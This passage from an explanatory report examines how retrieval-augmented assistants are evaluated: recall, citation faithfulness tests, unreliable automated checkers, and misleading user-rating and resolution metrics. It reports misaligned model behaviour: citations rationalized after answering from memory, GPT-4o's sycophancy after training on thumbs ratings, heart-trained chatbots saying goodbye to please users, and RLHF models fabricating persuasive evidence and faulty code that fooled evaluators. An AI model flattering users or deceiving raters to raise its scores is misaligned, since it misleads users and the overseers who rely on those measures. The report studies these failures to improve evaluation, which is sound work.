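People can also make up for a weak search engine by searching again. In Al-Maskari and colleagues' study, participants typically entered 4.1 queries per topic with the worse engine and 3.3 with the better one. An assistant that can rephrase its query and search again might compensate in the same way, so the recall of a single search may matter less for it than for an assistant that searches only once.

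### When recall is the right measure

Improving recall is the right goal when retrieval is the main bottleneck. On MuSiQue, another dataset in Bala's study, the first five results contained every needed document for only 18% of the questions. Better packing made no significant difference there, because it cannot add a document that the retriever didn't find. Better retrieval can also help a lot when the context is small. When Tian and colleagues gave a model only the top two documents, replacing keyword search with a neural retriever raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.48.

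Recall itself also matters when the user needs every relevant document. A single omission may harm a lawyer looking for all the emails about a contract or a researcher reviewing every trial of a drug. In Hersh and colleagues' study, searchers who retrieved a larger share of the relevant documents also found more of the correct items, even though the choice of ranking formula made no clear difference. Neighbour recall has a narrower use. After changing the index, an engineer needs it to check whether a faster search still returns the same documents as an exact one.

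For the router company, recall limits how many questions the assistant can answer from the help pages. The new retriever raised that limit from 70 questions to 90, so the team should not discard the retriever just because the number of correct answers stayed the same. The counts at each step show that most of the gain was lost in packing. If the team made room for more pages and kept the model from confusing similar routers, so that packing and reading each returned to their earlier 80% success rate, the new system would answer about 58 questions correctly instead of 44.

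## How can an answer cite the wrong document and pass the checks?

Even when the model receives the right help page, its answer may cite a different page, or cite the right page for a claim that page doesn't support. Teams usually look for these errors by automatically checking whether the cited text supports the claim. This check cannot detect several kinds of misleading citation, and it is sometimes wrong about whether the text supports the claim.

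### Four faults

The most obvious fault is citing a document that does not support the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's nightlife.

A citation can also be correct but not faithful, as when the model writes "Berlin" from memory and then cites a document that contains the same answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A reader can't detect it, because a model that had used the document would have written the same thing. Post-rationalization matters when the model's memory is out of date. If the router company corrects a help page, an assistant that answers from memory will keep giving the old instructions while linking to the corrected page.

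Sometimes the evidence concerns a different drug, product or person, as when the router company's assistant linked to a page about an older router.

The last fault is a statement that is accurate but misleading out of context. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI search answer about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer cited a source for the claim that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. It left out the source's explanation that the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery does, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations.

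| Fault | Check that can catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The document does not support the claim | Support check: does the cited text imply the claim? | Relevance check: is the document on a list of relevant ones? |
| The document supports the claim, but the model did not use it | Altering the documents and asking again | Support check |
| The evidence concerns a different drug, product or person | Entity check: does the evidence apply to the thing the user asked about? | Support check |
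| The claim is accurate but misleading out of context | A question about the specific omission, such as "Does the answer mention who benefits?" | Support check and entity check |

To check whether a cited text supports a claim, engineers give both to an LLM judge or to a smaller natural language inference (NLI) model trained to decide whether one text implies another.

A relevance check is weaker than a support check, because a relevant paper may not support the claim it is cited for. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports results on scientific questions that each came with ten candidate papers. All the papers that Claude Opus 4.7 cited were relevant, but an LLM judge found that they supported only 53% of its claims. For GPT-5.5, 90% of the cited papers were relevant and 42% of the claims were supported. Michaels and Johnson call the share of supported claims "citation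 faithfulness", although it measures whether the papers support the claims, not whether the model used them. They conclude that the models answered mostly from memory, but a strict judge could also produce low scores, and nobody had calibrated this one.

### The planting test

Let A be the set of retrieved documents, s a statement and a the document it cites. Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, the citation is faithful if

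$$a \in A, \qquad a \text{ supports } s, \qquad \text{and } a \text{ causally influenced } s$$

A support check covers only the second condition. To test the third, an experimenter has to change the documents and see what the model does. If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to some other document should not move it. Wallat and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
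2. The experimenters copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
3. They ask the question again and check whether the model now cites the altered document.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and in 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it. The researchers therefore report that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful.

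### A reproduction with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

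A model might have cited the altered document anyway, so they subtracted the rate without the planted phrase:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{phrase planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{no phrase planted})$$

The second term is zero for documents that the first answer did not cite, because removing the phrase restores the original input. The model always picked its most likely next word, so it then repeats its original answer.

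The control matters much more for documents that the answer had already cited for another sentence. The experimenters chose these documents because the original answer cited them, so the citation rate without planting is 100%. After planting, the model cites them 79% to 90% of the time, if a citation anywhere in the new answer counts. Without the control, that rate would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

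The main results are for retrieved but uncited passages. The last three columns show search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

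The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences explains its lower rates.

### Why 57% and 14% differ

Both studies used Natural Questions, and both main results are for retrieved documents that the first answer had not cited. The control is zero for these documents, so it cannot explain the gap.

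About half of the gap seems to come from how the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, 63% to 70% of the total. Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, because a model often repeats its own words even when nobody has planted them. If none of the answers excluded by Wallat and colleagues cited the altered document, their 57% would become 36% to 40% of all answers. Khan and Bhuyan also required the citation to belong to the sentence that matched the original claim. When they accepted a citation anywhere in the answer, their rate rose from 14.0% to 17.8%.

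The choice of documents may explain much of the remaining difference between the studies. Command R+ rates documents for relevance before it answers, and Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in documents it had rated relevant. Some of those documents may already have supported the claim, so citing them could be reasonable. Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The two studies' results for random documents are close, at 12% and 10.8%, which suggests that a difference between the models is not the main cause.

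The citation rules also differed. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could cite the altered document alongside the original. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered document only in place of the original.

The 14% measures how often a few copied words can move a citation. Neither figure is the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the Ledger example, the model had cited the right passage before the words were planted. The 14% might overstate unfaithfulness, because the altered passage does contain part of the claim and the model was instructed to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan mention this interpretation but did not check the flagged cases by hand. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, since a model may answer from memory and still keep its original citation.

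### Training on correct answers

The three search agents learned through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. One might expect that learning to find correct answers would also improve a model's citations.

Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of this. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate on all four, though the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

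Improvement was unlikely because the rewards depend only on the final answer and, for R-Search, the search steps. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage loses no reward. To teach faithful citation, Khan and Bhuyan suggest including the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted phrase. But a model trained this way might learn to ignore phrases at the end of a passage without using its sources any more faithfully.

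The experiment gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search. This made the comparison fair, but the experiment could not test whether agents cite better when they choose their own sources.

### Answers from memory

A different test shows more directly whether the model used the documents. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model is using the passages if it reports the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original.

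Among five Qwen models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. The four models with at least three billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore could not tell from a citation whether the model had used its sources.

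These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% when it moved by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. A model that normally relies on the passages may reject an absurd date. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's date and the one from memory, and added that the source looked wrong. The test measures which source the model follows when memory and documents conflict. When they agree, it is harder to tell which one the model used.

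Research on a model's internal activations suggests why its citations can fail to match its answers. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. One important signal was whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activations where the model wrote its answer mattered less than expected.

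Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer and can rely on shallow cues. This fits the planting results, where a few matching words led to a citation. But they studied one model, mostly with single-sentence documents and simple factual questions, and longer documents might involve other mechanisms.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies medical answers that present evidence about one drug as if it applied to another. Every claim in such an answer comes from a real document, so the answer can pass checks for invented facts, support and citations.

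A support check can miss a wrong citation when a claim doesn't say what it is about. Suppose a user asks about drug X, and the answer says "In a large trial, relapses fell by 40%" and cites a trial of drug Y. The sentence passes by itself because the trial did find that, but it misleads the reader, who takes it to be about drug X. The checker could detect the mismatch if it were given the claim "Drug X reduced relapses by 40%" instead.

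Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the most adversarial conditions, the models attributed evidence to the wrong drug in 8% to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical training had rates of up to 86.7%, so specialist training did not prevent the error. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, these misattributions disappeared, but the models made up claims instead. Filtering out documents about other drugs may therefore replace misattributed evidence with made-up claims unless the model also learns to indicate when evidence is missing.

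Caruzzo and colleagues found a lower rate in a deployed system, where the fault affected 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because fewer documents cover them and the retriever returns documents about similar drugs instead. The router company could have the same problem each time it releases a new model.

They also tested an entity check, which verifies that the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. It caught 98.7% of the faulty answers, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were faulty (its precision). If these figures hold in a system with a 7.8% fault rate, the check would catch 77 of the 78 faulty answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about two others. Precision would be lower in a system with fewer faults. At a fault rate of 1%, the check would catch about ten faulty answers in every 1,000 and still wrongly flag two or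 three others, so its precision would be about 79%.

### Accurate statements that mislead

An entity check would pass the answer about double mastectomy, because its source concerns the right operation. Wong and colleagues looked for such omissions on a larger scale in Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity, using 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as controversial. When they searched for a diagnosis by name, both systems always mentioned the dispute. When they searched for its symptoms, Google's answers mentioned it 56% of the time and Perplexity's 69%. An answer can list symptoms exactly as its source does and still leave a patient believing in a condition that many doctors doubt.

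When asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures, Google gave any figures on how common they were in only 4% of its answers, and Perplexity in 5%. Asking why a procedure is safe and asking why it is dangerous also led to largely different web pages as sources.

To detect these omissions, Wong and colleagues gave an LLM judge specific questions, such as whether the answer mentions that the condition is disputed, and checked a sample of its verdicts. This method works only for omissions that someone has anticipated. They studied only the answers, so their results do not show how many people were misled. Researchers could measure that by giving some people the answer and others the original source, then comparing their conclusions.

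### Evidence found and evidence used

A team that wants to know why answers fail can sort them by whether the retriever found the evidence and whether the model used it. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, did this for 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care, which Llama-3.1-8B answered from three retrieved passages:

| | Answer follows the passages | Answer does not follow the passages |
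|---|---|---|
| **Passages contain the answer** | Effective use: 49.2% | Information blindness: 8.5% |
| **Passages do not contain the answer** | Lucky guess: 33.9% | Correct rejection: 8.5% |

Each cell calls for a different response. Information blindness means that the model failed to use evidence it had, so the team should work on the prompt or the model. Many lucky guesses suggest that the retriever is missing evidence, even if users get correct answers for now. (A team also needs to rule out evidence that packing removed before the model read it.)

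The system's overall scores did not show this. Its accuracy was 71%, although the passages contained the answer to only 57.6% of the questions. An LLM judge gave the answers an average score of 0.84 out of 1 for how well they followed the passages, which looks reassuring.

Sivakumar and colleagues counted evidence as used when the judge gave the answer at least 0.7 for following the passages. This score measures whether the passages support the answer, so the table's "effective use" category could include answers that the model gave from memory and that happened to agree with a passage.

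"Lucky guess" is also a doubtful name, because the calculation does not check whether the answer is right. The two cells on the left contain 49 answers, but only about 42 of all 59 were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. And in every supposed lucky guess, one check found no answer in the passages while the judge rated the model's answer as following them. The model may have answered from memory, as Sivakumar and colleagues believe, or one of the two checks may have been wrong. Still, at least eight correct answers came without evidence that the first check could find.

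### When the checker is wrong

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, shows how a faulty check can reverse a comparison. The preregistered study compared ordinary RAG with a wiki that a language model had compiled from the same 24 research papers. In an analysis outside the registered plan, GPT-5.4 judged whether each cited claim had support.

The scoring program cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters. RAG's passages had about 2,500 characters and the wiki's about 430, so the cut affected 128 of RAG's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's. When the judge received the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed. Some of these changes were random, since 19 verdicts also changed when Cochran repeated the test with the cut in place.

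| Who judged the claims | RAG claims supported | Wiki claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, first run | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Human annotator 1 (sample) | 78% | 78% |
| Human annotator 2 (sample) | 78% | 86% |

The first run made the wiki look twice as reliable as RAG, and the corrected run favoured RAG. Two annotators labelled 50 claims from each system and found no clear difference between the systems. They agreed with each other on 94 of the 100 claims. In the first run, the judge agreed with one annotator on 54 claims and with the other on 50. After the correction, those figures rose to 69 and 65, below the 70 that Cochran had required in advance.

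In nearly all the remaining disagreements, the annotators rated a claim as supported and the judge rated it as only partly supported. In the first run, the judge had also flagged a hazard ratio (a measure of relative risk) of 1.38 as a mismatch with the 1.37 in the cited table. The table contained both figures, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

Asking a model for one overall grounding score may be even less reliable. Cochran also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each whole answer reflected its sources. Across 26 answers, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.04, so they hardly agreed on which answers were better grounded. The correlation was 0.81 when they rated how well an answer connected findings from different papers.

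Checkers can also be too lenient. Abbas and colleagues gave an NLI model the claims from their false-value test. When the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model made claims from memory, no cited passage contained the claimed value, because the researchers had replaced it. A good checker should have marked these claims down, but the NLI model gave them a higher average support score (0.33) than claims that came from the passages (0.21). It may have overlooked a wrong date in a passage that otherwise matched. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks fail because a model answering from memory chooses a source that agrees with it. That is a good reason to expect failure with ordinary documents, but it cannot explain this result, because the altered passages disagreed with the claims.

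The router company can test its own checker in a similar way, by taking some correct answers with correct citations and changing one detail in each cited page, such as the router's name or how long to hold the reset button. The checker should reject these citations and still accept those whose pages are unchanged. The team should also confirm that the checker receives the whole page, and have people label a sample of real answers, because a checker that catches altered details may still miss an omission.

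## Do ratings and resolution rates show that a user's problem was solved?

Ratings and resolution rates do not by themselves show that a user's problem was solved. A thumbs-up or a closed support conversation records only what the user did in the app, often before trying the answer. These signals may seem closer to the outcome than recall@10 or an LLM judge's score because they come from real users. But people click, keep typing, come back or fall silent for many reasons, and some of those reasons become more common when answers get worse.

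| Signal | What it records | How it can rise without a solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user liked a reply | Replies become warmer or more flattering |
| Engagement | The user sent more messages or queries | Poor answers force the user to ask again |
| Return visits | The user came back | The first answer didn't work |
| Deflection | No human agent took part | Customers give up or can't find a way to reach a person |
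| Resolution rate | The conversation met the company's definition of "solved" | More customers leave in silence, or the company changes the definition |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

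OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for being correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

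OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, gave generally favourable results before the launch. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

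The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on thumbs ratings, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change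 its training techniques and system prompts.

How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from the effects of the update's other changes, such as those to memory. The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, pointed out that the company's published specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI's launch tests still didn't measure it.

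### Training on hearts

An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence, because the researchers varied only the weight given to users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version produced in A/B tests.

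They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on predicted hearts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users in the A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

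The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so the experiment compared two proxies and does not show whether the users were better or worse off. Length bias cannot explain the result, because average reply length changed by 2% at most.

The farewells arose because users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This is a causal failure, like the router company's numbered steps. Both the goodbye and the heart had come from a satisfied user leaving, so the model learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, the user had only greeted the chatbot, and it answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. A support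 assistant with this habit would skip questions such as "Which router do you have?"

But the farewells account for little of the increase. At weight 0.3, an extra 2.1% of replies contained "bye". If each of those was twice as likely to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%, while the actual rise was 28%. Most of the rise probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading the replies and by using a sentiment classifier. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

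Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The other 99.9% of replies got no heart, so hearts give almost no information about most users. The 9.7% gain is also less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. The researchers randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the p-value as if every prompt were independent, even though one person may send many.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days later. The odds of retention were 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages that got a heart. But the most heavily trained version raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02% if the same relationship held. This estimate also assumes that hearts cause people to stay, but people who enjoy chatbots may simply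 be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

### Approving wrong answers

Hearts reward tone, but a company could instead ask users whether an answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people can tell. They gave 35 evaluators questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts. They compared models before and after RLHF:

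| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The middle columns give the false-pass rate of human approval on questions that both models got wrong. Overall approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried.

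*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. It found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages very short. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so the model could not learn to answer correctly and could earn a higher reward only by arguing more plausibly. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

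The critics reran the setting that used the general reward model and gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it ended at about 50%. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators.

The increases in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what a well-built training process would do. They are better evidence about how reliable human approval is as a measure. The evaluators could read the source and had a financial reason to be careful, but they still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers on the reading task. A customer who rates an answer before trying it is in no better position to judge it.

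### Same text, different rating

Ratings can also change when the answer stays the same. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer when a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had already answered, choosing at random between a replay and a fresh answer. The developers had meant replays to look like streaming, but because of how the server handled the two answers, the median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer.

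The researchers found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes (not ties) in both forms. The same text won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. The comparison based on the random draw, which uses answers to the same prompt, gave a similar penalty of 25.8 percentage points. In the optional labels attached to votes, voters were 23 points less likely to call a text complete when it was replayed, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

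Chen and colleagues can't say why this happened. Voters may think that an instant answer took less effort, or they may find text easier to follow as it unfolds. A replay also gives people more time to look for faults while the other answer is still appearing, so some of the "incorrect" labels could have been accurate. That would not explain why so few voters called the replayed answers complete. The prompts were also unusual, since the site could replay answers only to questions that several people had asked in the same words, such as what the capital of France is.

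The result means that a team relying on ratings can mistake a change in delivery for a change in quality. Suppose the router company starts storing its answers to common questions and showing them instantly. Ratings might fall sharply, with customers complaining that answers are incomplete and incorrect, even though every word is the same and just as many routers get fixed. The team could then waste weeks rewriting good answers. A competitor's higher ratings might also be due to how its text appears on the screen. To compare two versions fairly, the team has to show their answers in the same way.

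Among streamed answers, slower ones did not get detectably more or fewer votes. But each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. In a large collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, longer waits also made people less likely to continue. Chen and colleagues warn against treating continuation as a sign of satisfaction, because a user may stop once their question has been answered.

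### When worse results raise engagement

The opposite mistake is to treat more activity as a sign of success. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results.

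Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these short-term figures the bug was a triumph. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices. Revenue rises at first, but customers gradually go elsewhere. They split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

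A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the total number of queries can vary only through sessions per user and queries per session. A good change may move these two in opposite directions, because satisfied users come back more often but need fewer queries each time.

Suppose a typical user makes 40 queries a month, in 20 sessions of two queries each. After a harmful change to the search engine, the user makes 45 queries, in 18 sessions averaging 2.5 each. Total queries have risen by 12.5%, although the user comes back less often and has to work harder each time. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the key metric for search. They want queries per session to fall, but only if users complete their tasks, because the number also falls when people give up.

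Sessions per user would be a bad goal for the router company, because people return to a support assistant when something is broken, possibly the same thing as last time, whereas they return to a search engine because they have new questions and it served them well before. Return visits can therefore indicate success for one product and failure for another, and for a general chatbot they may be a mixture of both. A team needs to know why people came back before it can interpret return visits.

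### What counts as a resolution

Companies once tended to report the deflection rate of their customer support, which is the share of requests that no human agent had to handle. Deflection is easy to count, but it rises whenever a company makes its staff harder to reach. The Commonwealth Bank's claim that its bot had cut calls was a claim about deflection. Vendors of AI agents now prefer to report resolutions, which sound like the outcome itself. Zendesk, a large vendor of support software, argues in its marketing that "a conversation that simply ends" is not a resolution.

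Intercom, another large vendor, usually counts a conversation that simply ends as a resolution. The company charges $0.99 when Fin, its AI agent, resolves a conversation. A "confirmed resolution" requires a reply such as "That helped". An "assumed resolution" requires only that the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Intercom's documentation, a conversation counts as a resolution, and Intercom charges for it, even if the customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, Intercom does not charge. The resolution rate on Fin's dashboard combines confirmed and assumed resolutions, according to Fin's documentation.

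Intercom removes the resolution and the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. It also doesn't count silence as a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question, which is sensible because the customer hasn't been given an answer yet. But this second rule means that an assistant tuned to raise the metric would do better to guess at an answer than to ask which router the customer has, because a customer who gets a wrong guess and leaves counts as a success.

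Under the pricing plan it introduced in August 2024, Zendesk counted a resolution by a conversation bot after 72 hours of inactivity, provided that an AI evaluation had confirmed that the bot's response was relevant. The AI evaluated conversations in which the customer had given no feedback. According to another page about Zendesk's AI agents, a language model reads the text of the conversation to verify that the request "was actually satisfactorily resolved". Ada, a third vendor, also uses an automated assessment, which requires the agent's responses to be relevant, accurate and safe, among other things.

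These checks should remove some obvious failures, such as conversations where the customer left after an irrelevant reply. But a model that reads only the conversation is an LLM judge, and its verdict is a system-level check that does not show whether the router came back on. If a customer got clear instructions for the wrong router and left without replying, the conversation would contain little evidence of the failure.

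The definition of a resolution can also change while the service stays the same. Zendesk introduced two kinds of automated resolution in May 2026 (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). A "contained" resolution needs only a meaningful request that the AI agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" one has additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The reported rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes both. For example, if 40 out of 100 conversations are verified resolutions and another 20 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60%.

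Zendesk warned customers that their rates might rise, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. It also applied the new categories to conversations up to two years old, so the dashboard may not show a jump. A manager who compares the dashboard with slides from last year could still mistake the effect of the new definition for progress. Rates from different vendors are even harder to compare.

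### How much silence can hide

Suppose a company counts every silent customer as resolved. Let s be the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the problem, and q the share of the remaining customers who leave without complaint. If all the solved conversations count, the reported resolution rate is

$$R = s + (1 - s)\,q$$

and q is the metric's false-pass rate. Out of 1,000 customers of the router company, say the assistant solves the problem for 600. Of the other 400, half ask for a person and half give up. The company reports a resolution rate of 80%.

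Now the company moves the "talk to a person" button to a less visible place, and 100 of the customers who would have used it give up instead. The assistant still solves 600 problems, but the resolution rate rises to 90%, and deflection rises by the same amount. The 100 customers who gave up still have a broken connection, which the staff might have helped them fix.

Solving the equation for s gives (R − q)/(1 − q), so calculating s from the reported rate requires knowing q. With a reported rate of 80%, the assistant has solved 75% of the problems if 20% of the unhelped customers leave without replying, but only 33% if 70% do. Slow replies could also raise q. If support customers behave like the chatbot users in Chen and colleagues' study, they will send fewer follow-up messages to a slower assistant, and the metric will count some of that silence as success.

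Repeat contacts would expose part of the problem, but only if the company checks every channel customers use to come back. Intercom removes a resolution when the customer returns to the same conversation. Someone researching how teams measure resolution quality asked about customers who return through another channel in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a thread on Intercom's community forum, and wrote that they couldn't find anyone discussing it. One forum post doesn't show how often this happens. A vendor's dashboard can't show it either if the vendor has no data on the company's phone calls. Independent figures would need records that connect a customer's chats, emails and calls.

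The router company has such records for its own customers, so it could take every conversation counted as resolved in a month and check whether the same household contacted it again within two weeks, by any route, about the same fault. This would give a minimum for the number of false resolutions. To find the customers who gave up, the company would have to contact a random sample of those who didn't contact it again and ask whether their internet works.

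## Do systems with better scores help their users more?

Systems with better scores sometimes help their users more, but usually by less than their scores would lead one to expect. In one trial, language models that did very well on their own gave their users no measurable benefit. In another, a model improved clinicians' records but had no clear effect on patients. Scores and results have risen together most clearly in paid work where a finished product goes straight to an assessor.

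Most of the trials answer the question only indirectly, because they compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. This shows whether a system with good scores helps at all. Only a few trials compare systems with different scores. The models are also often old by the time the results are published, which can be more than a year after the first user joins the trial.

### Medical advice for the public

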